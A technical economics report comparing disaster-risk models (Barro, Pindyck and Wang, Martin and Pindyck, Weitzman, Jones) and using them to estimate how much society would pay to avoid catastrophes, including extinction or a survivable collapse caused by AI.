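Removing disaster risk reduces 1/V to 0.0421, which raises V from 20.7 to V* = 23.7. Society's willingness to pay is then 1 − (20.7/23.7)², or about 24 percent of output every year. Barro's own figure is 24.0 percent.

This figure assumes that removing disasters leaves expected growth unchanged. Disasters lower average growth by about half a percentage point a year, so the calculation assumes that growth in normal years slows from 2.5 to 2.0 percent once they are gone. The figure therefore measures only how much people dislike the uncertainty. If normal growth stays at 2.5 percent, people also gain the output that disasters would have destroyed, and WTP rises to 32.5 percent. There is no obvious reason why a policy that prevented disasters would slow normal growth, so the higher figure is the better guide to its value.

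Removing ordinary fluctuations is worth only 1.6 percent in the same model. That is still about twenty times the 0.08 percent above, because each shock in Barro's model permanently changes the level of output. Multiplying 0.08 percent by V (20.7) gives almost exactly his result.

In another version of Barro's model, people can change how much they save. They would invest more without disasters, and WTP rises from 32.5 to 35.7 percent. This version assumes people can turn consumption into capital at no extra cost. Pindyck and Wang calculate that this assumption makes consumption only 0.38 times investment, compared with 2.84 times in American data. None of these WTP figures includes the value of lives lost in a war or an epidemic.

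### How much depends on risk aversion

Barro repeated the calculation for lower values of γ. He reported the result with faster growth only for γ = 4, and the other entries in the last column come from extending his formula.

| γ | Equity premium | V | WTP, expected growth fixed | WTP, expected growth rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.9% | 20.7 | 24.0% | 32.5% |
| 3.5 | 3.9% | 18.7 | 16.1% | About 24% |
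| 3 | 2.6% | 18.7 | 11.8% | About 20% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 37.1 | 4.6% | About 22% |

Barro concludes that the large gains depend on substantial risk aversion, and he would set aside results for γ below 3.5, where the model's premium is too low. His conclusion holds for the gains from removing uncertainty alone. The last column is much less sensitive to γ, because losing an average of half a percent of output a year matters even to people who hardly mind risk. Part of the 22 percent at γ = 1 comes from the high V, which gives more weight to the distant future. With V at 20.7, the gain would be about 12 percent.

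The elasticity matters less. With γ = 4 and expected growth held fixed, willingness to pay falls from 24.7 percent when θ is 0.25 to 17.3 percent when θ is 4.

A γ of 3 with a p of 4.1 percent fits the same premium as Barro's main case, but he finds that it raises WTP from 24 to 60 percent. The increase is this large because he leaves the effective discount rate at 2.7 percent, at which V rises to about 47 and the model's riskless return falls to about −2.4 percent. If we raise the discount rate until the riskless return is 1 percent, as in his main case, WTP at fixed expected growth is only about 26 percent. A model's WTP is therefore credible only if the model matches the return on bills as well as the premium. Even then, the two cases differ if removing disasters raises expected growth. WTP is then about 43 percent with a γ of 3 and 32.5 percent in the main case, because more frequent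 disasters destroy more output on average.

Few policies could remove all disasters, so the value of a small change in p, the disaster probability, is often more useful to know. In Barro's main case, raising p by a tenth, from 1.70 to 1.87 percent a year, does as much harm as losing 2.6 percent of output every year. If expected growth also falls, the equivalent loss is 3.6 percent.

### Inferring catastrophes from share returns

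Barro's estimate of willingness to pay depends on his list of past collapses. Pindyck and Wang (2013), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, point out that some of the most feared dangers, such as nuclear terrorism, have no comparable record. They instead infer the frequency and size of catastrophes from financial data. The figures here come from the paper's October 2012 revision.

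In Pindyck and Wang's model, shocks destroy part of the economy's capital, which includes skills and know-how as well as buildings and machines. Share prices move in proportion to capital, so Pindyck and Wang can estimate ordinary volatility, the frequency of sudden shocks and the distribution of their sizes from the variance, skewness and kurtosis of monthly American share returns from 1947 to 2008. Skewness measures how lopsided returns are, and kurtosis measures how often they are extreme. An equity premium of 6.6 percent then implies a γ of 3.1.

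They estimate that a shock occurs every 1.4 years on average and destroys about 4 percent of capital. Losses of at least 15 percent have a probability of 1.7 percent a year, the same as Barro's p, but these losses average about 19 percent, compared with 29 percent on Barro's list. A loss of at least 30 percent occurs about once in 5,300 years, whereas Barro's count implies about once in 146 years.

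Pindyck and Wang express willingness to pay as the highest permanent tax on consumption that people would accept to limit the loss from any shock. The results below assume an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1.5.

| Largest loss still possible | Highest acceptable tax on consumption |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| 5% | 31.6% |
| 10% | 15.9% |
| 15% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
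| 30% | 0.2% |

Most of the 52 percent is for removing small shocks. The tax for limiting losses to 15 percent, the closest match to Barro's disasters, is only 6.7 percent. Insurance against losses of at least 15 percent would cost 7.3 percent of consumption a year, but insurance only moves a loss from one person to another and can't restore what the whole economy has lost.

Pindyck and Wang's estimates changed greatly between drafts. In an early version, they put the frequency of shocks at about 1.5 percent a year and the average loss per shock at about 30 percent, close to Barro's figures. By 2012, they estimated that shocks were about fifty times as frequent and one-seventh as large, which raised the average loss per year from roughly 0.45 to 3 percent. In a 2010 draft, they reported evidence that the elasticity of intertemporal substitution was below 0.5, but their later figures mostly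 assume 1.5.

A serious weakness of the method is that it treats every movement in share prices as a gain or loss of real capital. This makes consumption in the model about as volatile as the stock market, with a standard deviation of 13.5 percent a year from ordinary fluctuations alone. Barro uses 2 percent, based on actual consumption. This difference is the main reason removing ordinary fluctuations is worth 44 percent of consumption in Pindyck and Wang's model but only 1.6 percent in Barro's.

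The estimates for large catastrophes are also an extrapolation, since the American data contain no sudden loss of capital of 10 percent or more. In Pindyck and Wang's model, losses above 10 percent average 13.7 percent, well below the 21.5 percent average of the consumption disasters that Barro and Jin counted, which start at 9.5 percent. Pindyck and Wang found the comparison reassuring because they calculated an average of about 14 percent from Barro and Jin's tail exponent, but that would be the average only if the power law included losses down to zero.

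### Two catastrophes at once

Barro's 24 or 32.5 percent is the value of removing all disasters at once. Governments usually consider one danger at a time, and *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that the values of removing each disaster separately don't sum to the value of removing them all.

Their simplest example has two dates, today and a later one. Consumption, C, is 1 today. Two catastrophes are certain to occur before the later date unless the government averts them, and each halves consumption. They set γ at 2 and ignore discounting, so well-being at each date is −1/C.

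| | Later consumption | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Both catastrophes happen | 1/4 | −1 − 4 = −5 |
| One happens | 1/2 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| Neither happens | 1 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

Giving up a share w of consumption at both dates divides total well-being by 1 − w. This gives three values for WTP:

- If only one catastrophe threatens, people would pay w to move from −3 to −2. Setting 2/(1 − w) equal to 3 gives 33 percent.
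- If both threaten and the government can avert one, 3/(1 − w) = 5 gives 40 percent.
- If the government can avert both, 2/(1 − w) = 5 gives 60 percent, not 80.

The second catastrophe raises the value of averting the first from 33 to 40 percent of consumption because it makes people poorer later, and each unit of consumption is worth more to them when they are poorer. Averting both is worth less than 80 percent because people who have already given up 40 percent of their consumption find a further sacrifice more painful.

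Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project passes its own cost-benefit test, because averting one catastrophe alone is worth 40 percent of consumption. Averting one raises well-being from −5 to −3/0.65, or −4.62. Averting both gives −2/0.65², or −4.73, which is better than doing nothing but worse than averting one. Once the government has averted the first catastrophe, averting the second is worth only 33 percent of remaining consumption. That is less than the 35 percent it costs, so the government should not avert the second.

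### Choosing among many catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck extend this to catastrophes that strike at random and can recur. Let w be the WTP to avert a catastrophe while all the others remain, and τ the permanent tax needed to avert it. They convert both into changes in well-being:

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

The best group of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of

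(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

The benefits of averting catastrophes add while the costs multiply, so each extra project needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost than the one before to be worthwhile. After averting one catastrophe with benefit B₁, a government should avert a second, with benefit B₂ and cost K₂, only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁.

There is no simple way to pick the group. Starting with the best single project can fail, as another of their examples shows. With γ at 2, suppose one catastrophe has a WTP of 50 percent and a cost of 33 percent, and two others each have a WTP of 37.5 percent and a cost of 20 percent. If the government could avert only one, it should choose the first, which scores 1.33. Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting only the two smaller ones scores 1.41, the highest of any combination. In general, the government has to compare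 every combination, although it can ignore any project whose cost exceeds its WTP.

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven catastrophes, using what they call rough numbers.

| Catastrophe | Chance per year | Average loss | Cost | WTP at γ = 2 | WTP at γ = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | Only at γ = 4 |
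| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Only at γ = 2 |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Only at γ = 2 |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No |

Each project passes the test on its own at both values of γ. At γ = 4 the seven WTPs add up to 91 percent, but the WTP to avert all seven together is only 44 percent. A higher γ raises the relative value of the climate project because a climate catastrophe is rare but severe, whereas storms and bioterrorism cause smaller losses more often.

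Many of the inputs are guesses. For the annual chance of nuclear terrorism, Martin and Pindyck average one estimate that implies 7 percent with others that imply 0.5 percent. Their figure for the loss from a mega-virus comes mostly from converting deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. They count the death of 3.5 percent of the population as a 17.5 percent loss of consumption.

Using the simple test would do little harm here, because finding the best selection matters much less than averting the worst catastrophes. By the paper's figures, averting all seven catastrophes leaves people worse off than the best selection by about 1 percent of consumption at γ = 2 and 2 percent at γ = 4. At γ = 4, the best selection is worth as much as a 50 percent increase in consumption, compared with averting nothing.

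The result also depends on the utility function. Martin and Pindyck use an older one in which γ determines both risk aversion and the intertemporal elasticity, and they show that each project can be judged separately when γ is 1. The interaction reverses with Barro's elasticity of 2. In his main case with faster growth, removing half of the disaster risk is worth 17.0 percent of consumption, and removing the rest is then worth 18.6 percent of what people have at that point. The second half is worth more because removing risk raises V when the elasticity is above 1, and a higher V increases the loss from the remaining yearly risk. Under those preferences, a government should avert every catastrophe that passes its own cost-benefit test, and perhaps some that narrowly fail. The warning against averting too many catastrophes therefore requires an elasticity below 1, and economists still dispute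 whether it is that low.

### Willingness to pay is not a budget

How much a society should spend depends on both its WTP and how much risk the money removes. Pindyck and Wang compare WTP to a reservation price, the highest price a buyer would accept. Removing the risk might cost far less than that, or it might be impossible at any price people would pay.

Suppose a government can spend 1, 2 or 3 percent of consumption on preventing disasters. The first percent removes a fifth of the yearly risk, the second another tenth, and the third another fiftieth. In Barro's main case, with expected growth allowed to rise, the three levels of spending are worth about 7.0, 10.4 and 11.1 percent of consumption. The third percent adds only 0.7 points of benefit, less than it costs, so the government should stop at 2 percent, even though removing all disasters would be worth 32.5 percent.

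A partial reduction in risk can still be worth more than a proportional share of the value of eliminating it. In Martin and Pindyck's illustration at γ = 4, eliminating the risk of a mega-virus is worth 30.9 percent of consumption, and halving its probability is worth 20.8 percent. They also consider a case in which each further reduction in a catastrophe's probability raises costs by the same proportion. The government should then avert at most one catastrophe partly and each of the others either completely or not at all, unless two happen to have the same ratio of benefits to costs.

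For real policies, the effect on disaster risk is often the least certain number in the calculation. Barro's example is European integration, which many of its founders supported to prevent another war. If it reduced p by even a tenth, its value in his model would be several percent of output every year. But he notes that making France and Germany share monetary and fiscal policies could create more conflict than it prevents, and integration would then have a negative value in the same model.

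## Where a consumption loss ends and extinction begins

The disaster models work only if some consumption remains after the disaster. With γ above 1, utility is proportional to −1/c^(γ−1), so it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. At γ = 4, it becomes eight times as negative each time consumption halves. Any chance of a total loss, b = 1, therefore outweighs everything else, and people would give up almost all they have to remove it.

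The problem starts well before b reaches 1. In Barro's main case, γ is 4 and the price-dividend ratio V is 20.7. If a new danger has a one-in-a-million chance of striking each year, his formula gives the values below for removing it.

| Loss if the danger strikes | WTP, as a share of consumption every year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

Hardly anyone would live on a twentieth of their income to escape a danger that strikes once in a million years, so the formula is unreliable for losses that deep. The question is how large a loss can be before the formula stops being reliable.

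### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Losses can be unlimited even if nobody assigns a definite probability to losing everything. Weitzman (2009) proved this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* with what he called the dismal theorem, which has four premises.

1. Relative risk aversion stays above some positive number however poor people become. An extra unit of consumption therefore becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero.
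2. The logarithm of future consumption is μ + s·Z. Here μ is its expected value, Z is a random shock and s is the scale that multiplies the shock. In the climate case, s reflects how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases.
3. Nobody knows s. People estimate it from a finite number of observations, n, and a starting belief proportional to s^(−k), which makes large values unlikely but never impossible.
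4. Nothing people know in advance puts a limit on the damage.

If Z followed a normal distribution and people knew s, very large losses would be so improbable that the average value of an extra unit of consumption would be finite. Because people don't know s, they have to average over all its possible values, which turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution with fatter tails. The chance that log consumption falls by y then shrinks only as a power of y, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, as e^(γy). Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the average is infinite for every positive γ. More data makes the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite for any finite n.

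Weitzman's tail is much fatter than the one Barro and Jin fitted to past disasters. In log consumption, the probability under their power law shrinks exponentially, as e^(−αy), so their average is finite whenever α exceeds γ. No such condition makes the average finite in Weitzman's model.

### Floors, caps and the value of life

Nordhaus (2010) points out in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem needs both a very fat tail and unlimited marginal utility. He examined two databases of historical consumption disasters and found their tails too thin to produce the result. This is reassuring about wars and depressions, but Weitzman was writing about dangers with little or no historical record.

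Nordhaus's objection to the utility function is stronger. With γ above 1, the function implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption, even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). He also notes that an infinite expected loss need not affect policy. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to the choice between policies.

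In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) proposes a cap on marginal utility. He argues that zero consumption usually means death, so as consumption approaches zero, an extra unit of it should become very valuable but not infinitely so. In his example, a temperature rise of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, and relative risk aversion, γ, is 2. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of T, each with about a 10 percent chance of a rise above 4.5 degrees. Without a cap, the average value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 times normal under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one.

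Caps at different levels give very different results in this example:

| Cap on the value of an extra unit | Average, thin tail | Average, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| Its value at 6 degrees (an 86% loss) | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| Its value at 10 degrees (a 91% loss) | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Ten times its value at 10 degrees, for all larger rises | 20 | 57 |

When the cap is low, the thin tail is more alarming than the fat one, as Pindyck says can happen, but when the cap is high, the fat tail matters much more. More generally, Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues derive the conditions a utility function must meet for a cost-benefit analysis to avoid this fragility. Power utility, the kind used in the disaster models, fails these conditions when tails are heavy.

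Weitzman had anticipated such replies. He says that any bound removes the infinity but leaves a number that depends on the bound, which nobody knows well. His own version has a floor, D, below which people die, and gives death a utility of zero. The floor depends on λ, the value of a life as a multiple of a year's consumption:

D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1))

For an ordinary life he suggests a λ of about 100, which sets the floor at 1 percent of present consumption when γ = 2. People would then give up 33 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of death. For the end of civilisation he tries a λ of 1,000, and the share rises to 83 percent.

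Weitzman's reply is persuasive for civilisation as a whole, because we have no market or survey from which to estimate λ. It is weaker for the deaths of people alive today. People regularly accept small risks of death for money, such as by taking dangerous jobs, and we can use their choices to estimate a finite value of life, though only roughly.

### Extinction in Jones's model

Charles Jones builds his models of AI on that finite value. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, death ends utility instead of driving it to minus infinity. The loss is the life a person would otherwise have had. A year of life at consumption c has utility

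u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Death has a utility of zero. Jones sets the constant ū so that a year of life in the United States is worth six years of consumption. This ratio comes from valuing the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year, and dividing by annual consumption of about $40,000.

Suppose each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10/1 = 10 years of consumption. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, so eventually they should stop. Suppose a year of life is initially worth 6 years of consumption. If γ is 1 (log utility), its value reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33 percent. If γ is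 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the cumulative risk is 4 percent.

The result for log utility is sensitive to the risk of extinction. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the limit drops to 10/2 = 5, which is below 6, so people should not use the technology at all.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which everyone either dies at once or enjoys faster growth from then on. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting to get that faster growth instead of ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. The row for γ = 4 extends his formula, and the top row uses γ = 1.01 instead of exactly 1.

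| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 26% |

With γ above 1, utility can never exceed ū, so even infinite consumption adds little to a comfortable life. But in the last column, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, and people should accept an extinction risk of about one in four at any γ from 2 to 4. Diminishing marginal utility does not shrink the benefit of longer lives, because a lower death rate, like extinction, changes how many years people live.

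Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks.

### What to spend on reducing the risk

If AI development goes ahead anyway, people can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) values a life at $10 million, the figure American agencies typically use. Removing a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 a person, which exceeds annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over two decades, this is more than 5 percent of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

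How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In the main case of the March 2025 version, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With γ at 2 and no weight on future generations, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year. He then runs 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from ranges he chose. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in 65 percent of them, and spending nothing is best in 33 percent.

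These results look too high, because the main case fails Jones's own $10 million test. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but the resulting reduction in risk from 1 to 0.67 percent is worth only about $33,000. The formula appears to include the cost of only one of the ten years. If we include all ten, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, and in a rough recalculation over the same ranges, some spending is worthwhile in only about one case in six.

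The $100,000 figure gives a simpler test that does not depend on this formula. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of death by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Whether safety spending can lower it that much is an empirical question, and Jones's ranges for its effectiveness are assumptions.

### Why γ works differently in the two models

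In a disaster model, a higher γ makes a partial loss worse, because it makes each unit of consumption more valuable to people who have become poorer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. After consumption doubles, an extra unit is worth a quarter of its former value at γ = 2 and a sixteenth at γ = 4, so a higher γ reduces the gain from growth.

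Jones and Weitzman take the value of life from outside the model, so a higher γ makes paying more painful without making death any worse. In Weitzman's example with λ at 100, raising γ from 2 to 4 lowers WTP to avoid the 0.5 percent chance of death from 33 percent to 26 percent. The same change would raise WTP to avoid a partial collapse.

The equity premium provides evidence about losses, while Jones's model depends on how much people gain from becoming much richer. Using a γ of 3 or 4 from share prices in that model would mean accepting an extinction risk of only 1 or 2 percent for faster growth, but the same γ applies to both losses and gains only because the utility function assumes that it does. Barro's later models add another difficulty, since they use a separate parameter, θ, set at 0.5, for attitudes to consumption at different dates, while Jones's γ represents both these attitudes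 and attitudes to risk.

We can check a high γ against the value of life. American GDP per person has doubled in the past 40 years, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* If consumption also doubled, a γ of 4 implies that Americans 40 years ago valued a year of life at less than half a year's consumption, which is very hard to believe. Jones cites Sherwin Rosen's argument that a year of life should be worth at least one year's consumption, since people who die lose that consumption anyway. The implied value is 1.1 years' consumption at γ = 3 and 2.5 years' at γ = 2.

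A γ of 4 is therefore a poor choice for Jones's model, even if it describes how investors price shares. A γ of 3 is barely acceptable, and 2 is easier to defend. Chetty's evidence on how people respond to higher wages may be more relevant than share prices, because it concerns people getting richer. It suggests a γ of 2 at most and perhaps about 1. Across that range, the risk worth accepting for faster growth varies from 4.9 to 35 percent, so Jones's model does not give a precise answer either.

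### How large a loss the disaster models can handle

Jones's formula for the value of life also shows where a pure consumption model fails. The table shows how far consumption would have to fall permanently from the current American level for a year of life to be worth only one year's consumption under the formula, and how far it would have to fall for living to be no better than death.

| γ | A year of life is worth one year's consumption | No better than death |
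|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 86% |
| 3 | 52% | 72% |
| 4 | 40% | 63% |
| 6.4 | 26% | 48% |

The last column shows a fault in the formula and is weak evidence about real lives. A power function that fits moderate losses falls too steeply at very low consumption. Jones notes that American living standards are about 50 times those of the least developed countries, where people plainly value their lives.

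These limits apply to permanent losses. At γ = 4, a fall in consumption lasting one year would have to reach about 89 percent to be as bad as losing the remaining 40 years of life. The models can therefore handle deep wartime falls if consumption soon recovers.

The limits matter more when γ is high. With Barro and Jin's double power law for consumption, and counting only disasters above the cutoff, falls beyond 72 percent account for about 13 percent of the average that determines WTP at γ = 3. At γ = 4, 47 percent of that average comes from falls beyond 63 percent, which the formula treats as worse than death at that γ.

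Deaths also limit how far a model that counts only lost consumption can be used. At γ = 3, a permanent 30 percent fall in consumption reduces each survivor's well-being every year by the equivalent of 52 percent of a year's consumption, valued at today's marginal utility. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, each 1 percent of the population that dies adds about 6 percentage points to that loss. A model that ignores deaths therefore leaves out only about a tenth of the total loss if 1 percent die, but more than a third if 5 percent die.

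When γ is 3 or 4, a pure consumption model is defensible for lasting losses from about 10 percent to 40 or 50 percent, provided that far fewer than 5 percent of people die. For losses above that range and up to about 60 or 70 percent, its results are rough and probably too high. For larger losses, or if many people die, economists need a model with an explicit value of life.

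## Willingness to pay to avoid a survivable AI-driven collapse

We found no published calculation of what a society would pay to avoid an AI-driven collapse that people survive. Except where a source is named, we calculated the willingness to pay (WTP) figures below using Barro's model, values of γ from the equity premium, and an assumed probability of an AI-driven collapse. Readers can use a different probability in the same formulas.

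### Disaster models that economists have applied to AI

The closest application is *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which models share prices. Each year has a 0.1 to 1 percent chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. Total consumption rises by 50 percent, but the typical household's share of it halves, so that household consumes 25 percent less. The rest goes to the owners of private AI companies. Households can't buy stakes in those companies, so they buy shares in listed AI companies as partial insurance. With γ at 4, a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, listed AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times.

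Chen does not calculate WTP, but one example comes close. In it, households can block AI development by permanently giving up 1 percent of their consumption. With γ at 10, they choose to block it even though 70 percent of survivable singularities would raise their share of consumption. This result warrants caution because AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns in the preface that the proposition behind the example is incorrect as written, though it holds if extinction risk is left out.

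Chen's singularity is also not a collapse in the sense used here, because consumption per person rises. Society could therefore compensate the losers instead of preventing the event. In another of Chen's examples, output grows tenfold while the typical household's consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners would leave that household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if 27 percent of the revenue were wasted. After a collapse, no tax could make up everyone's losses, because there would be less to share.

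In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) model productivity booms as rare events. They infer the size of a boom from the capital spending of the five largest American technology firms, and find that one boom multiplies AI productivity by about 2.7. Their model values a gain, so we can't use it to estimate what people would pay to avoid a loss.

Other work on AI and welfare concerns extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how large a chance of immediate extinction a society should accept if AI would otherwise raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the largest acceptable chance is 45 percent at γ = 1, 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at γ = 2.

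The steep drop depends on how they measure consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which life is no better than death. At γ = 2, such people already have 99.998 percent of the highest utility they could reach, so faster growth is worth almost nothing to them. The figures for γ above 1 would be much higher with a more realistic subsistence level. These figures also concern the end of consumption rather than a partial loss.

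### A single chance of collapse

An AI-driven collapse could be a one-time or a recurring danger. A botched transition to much more capable systems might happen only once, while cyberattacks on power and payment networks could threaten every generation. Martin and Pindyck draw the same distinction between a climate catastrophe, which might happen only once, and a mega-virus, which could return.

We start with the one-off case. Suppose there is a total chance π that everyone's consumption immediately and permanently falls by the fraction b. If the collapse does not happen now, the danger is over. The WTP follows in four steps, for γ above 1:

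1. Under constant relative risk aversion, multiplying consumption at every date by k multiplies lifetime utility by k^(1−γ). Let lifetime utility without the risk be −A. It is negative because γ is above 1.
2. With the risk, expected utility is −A · [1 − π + π(1−b)^(1−γ)].
3. If people give up a share w of consumption for ever to remove the risk, utility is −A · (1−w)^(1−γ).
4. At the highest acceptable w, these two are equal. A cancels, which leaves

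WTP = 1 − [1 + π((1−b)^(1−γ) − 1)]^(−1/(γ−1))

With log utility (γ = 1), the formula becomes 1 − (1−b)^π.

For example, let π be 5 percent, b be 0.5 and γ be 4. Then (1−b)^(1−γ) is 0.5^(−3), or 8. The term in square brackets is 1 + 0.05 × 7 = 1.35, its cube root is 1.105, and 1 − 1/1.105 is about 9.5 percent. People would give up about 9.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 5 percent chance of losing half of it.

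Because A cancels, the result does not depend on the discount rate, the growth rate or the risk of ordinary wars and depressions. It does not depend on the intertemporal elasticity either, since people learn at once whether the collapse has happened. In Martin and Pindyck's two-date example, a second catastrophe made people willing to pay more to avert the first. That does not happen here, because the collapse and the payment both reduce consumption by a fixed proportion at every date.

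The table gives the WTP to remove a 5 percent chance of collapse.

| | 30% loss | 50% loss | 64% loss | 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (π × b) | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| WTP at γ = 1 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| WTP at γ = 2 | 2.1% | 4.8% | 8.2% | 17% |
| WTP at γ = 3 | 2.5% | 6.7% | 13.5% | 33% |
| WTP at γ = 4 | 3.0% | 9.5% | 20.9% | 48% |

The first row shows what people would pay if they cared only about the average loss. At γ = 4, they would pay twice as much to avoid a 30 percent loss and almost four times as much to avoid a 50 percent loss. At γ = 2, the upper limit implied by Chetty's evidence on working hours, WTP is less than twice the average loss in both cases. At γ = 5.2, the value Huang and colleagues need to match share returns, WTP is 3.7 percent for the 30 percent loss and 13.8 percent for the 50 percent loss.

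The figures of 33 and 48 percent in the last column are far too high, because at γ = 3 or 4 the formula makes an 80 percent loss worse than death. With Jones's value of life, people would pay only 21 percent of their consumption at γ = 3, or 19 percent at γ = 4, to remove a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. The 20.9 percent figure for a 64 percent loss at γ = 4 is slightly too high for the same reason. The first two columns are much safer to use.

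### When the size of the loss is uncertain

Nobody knows how deep an AI-driven collapse would be. We can include this uncertainty in the formula by replacing (1−b)^(1−γ) with its average over the possible sizes of the collapse. As with the equity premium, using only the average size gives an answer that is too low.

Suppose π is 5 percent and γ is 4. If a collapse would reduce consumption by exactly 30 percent, WTP is 3.0 percent. If the loss is instead equally likely to be 10 or 50 percent, the average loss is still 30 percent, but WTP rises to 5.5 percent, because increasing the loss from 30 to 50 percent lowers utility by more than reducing it from 30 to 10 percent raises it.

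The same thing happens with the sizes of past disasters. For Barro's 60 falls in GDP, the average of (1−b)^(−3) is 4.05. The square bracket in the formula is then 1 + 0.05 × 3.05 = 1.1525, and WTP is 4.6 percent, about three times the average loss of 1.45 percent. If any collapse were certain to be 29 percent, the mean size on Barro's list, WTP would be only 2.8 percent. That fixed size would have to be about 37 percent to give a WTP of 4.6 percent.

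If the tail is fat enough, the formula implies that people would give up everything to remove the risk, however small π was. With a γ of 4, this happens when the tail exponent α is 3 or less, which Barro and Jin's data don't rule out. But if we assume that a collapse can't be worse than death, WTP has an upper limit. With Jones's value of life, γ = 4 and π = 5 percent, that limit is 19 percent, the figure for certain death in a collapse, whatever the distribution of collapse sizes.

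Uncertainty about π is simpler to handle, because expected utility is linear in π. Someone who thinks the chance of collapse is equally likely to be 1 or 9 percent should pay the same as someone who is sure it is 5 percent.

### A danger that returns every year

If AI could cause a collapse in any year, we need a yearly probability, q, instead of a total chance. Barro's formula gives the value of removing a risk that the economy already faces. Here we add a new risk to his economy, which already has its ordinary disasters, and ask what people would pay to be rid of it. The new risk raises 1/V, the inverse of the price-dividend ratio, by

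(1−θ) · q · ((1−b)^(1−γ) − 1)/(γ−1)

In Barro's model, well-being is proportional to V^(1/(1−θ)), so

WTP = 1 − [1 + V · q · (1−θ) · ((1−b)^(1−γ) − 1)/(γ−1)]^(−1/(1−θ))

V in this formula is its value before we add the AI risk (20.7 in Barro's main case). The formula includes both the output that collapses destroy and people's dislike of the uncertainty. It also allows for more than one collapse.

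The results below assume that q is 0.1 percent a year, or one collapse in a thousand years on average, and that θ is 0.5. The second row uses the V of 18.7 that Barro reports for γ = 3.

| | 30% loss | 50% loss | 64% loss | 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTP at γ = 4 | 1.3% | 4.7% | 12.7% | 51% |
| WTP at γ = 3 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 6.0% | 19% |

The last column is unreliable here too. For the smaller losses, removing a permanent yearly probability q of collapse is worth roughly as much as removing an immediate one-off chance of V × q. At V = 20.7, a permanent danger of 0.1 percent a year is therefore about as bad as a single 2.1 percent chance today. The yearly danger would take about 51 years to add up to a 5 percent chance of at least one collapse, but people put less weight on collapses that are decades away.

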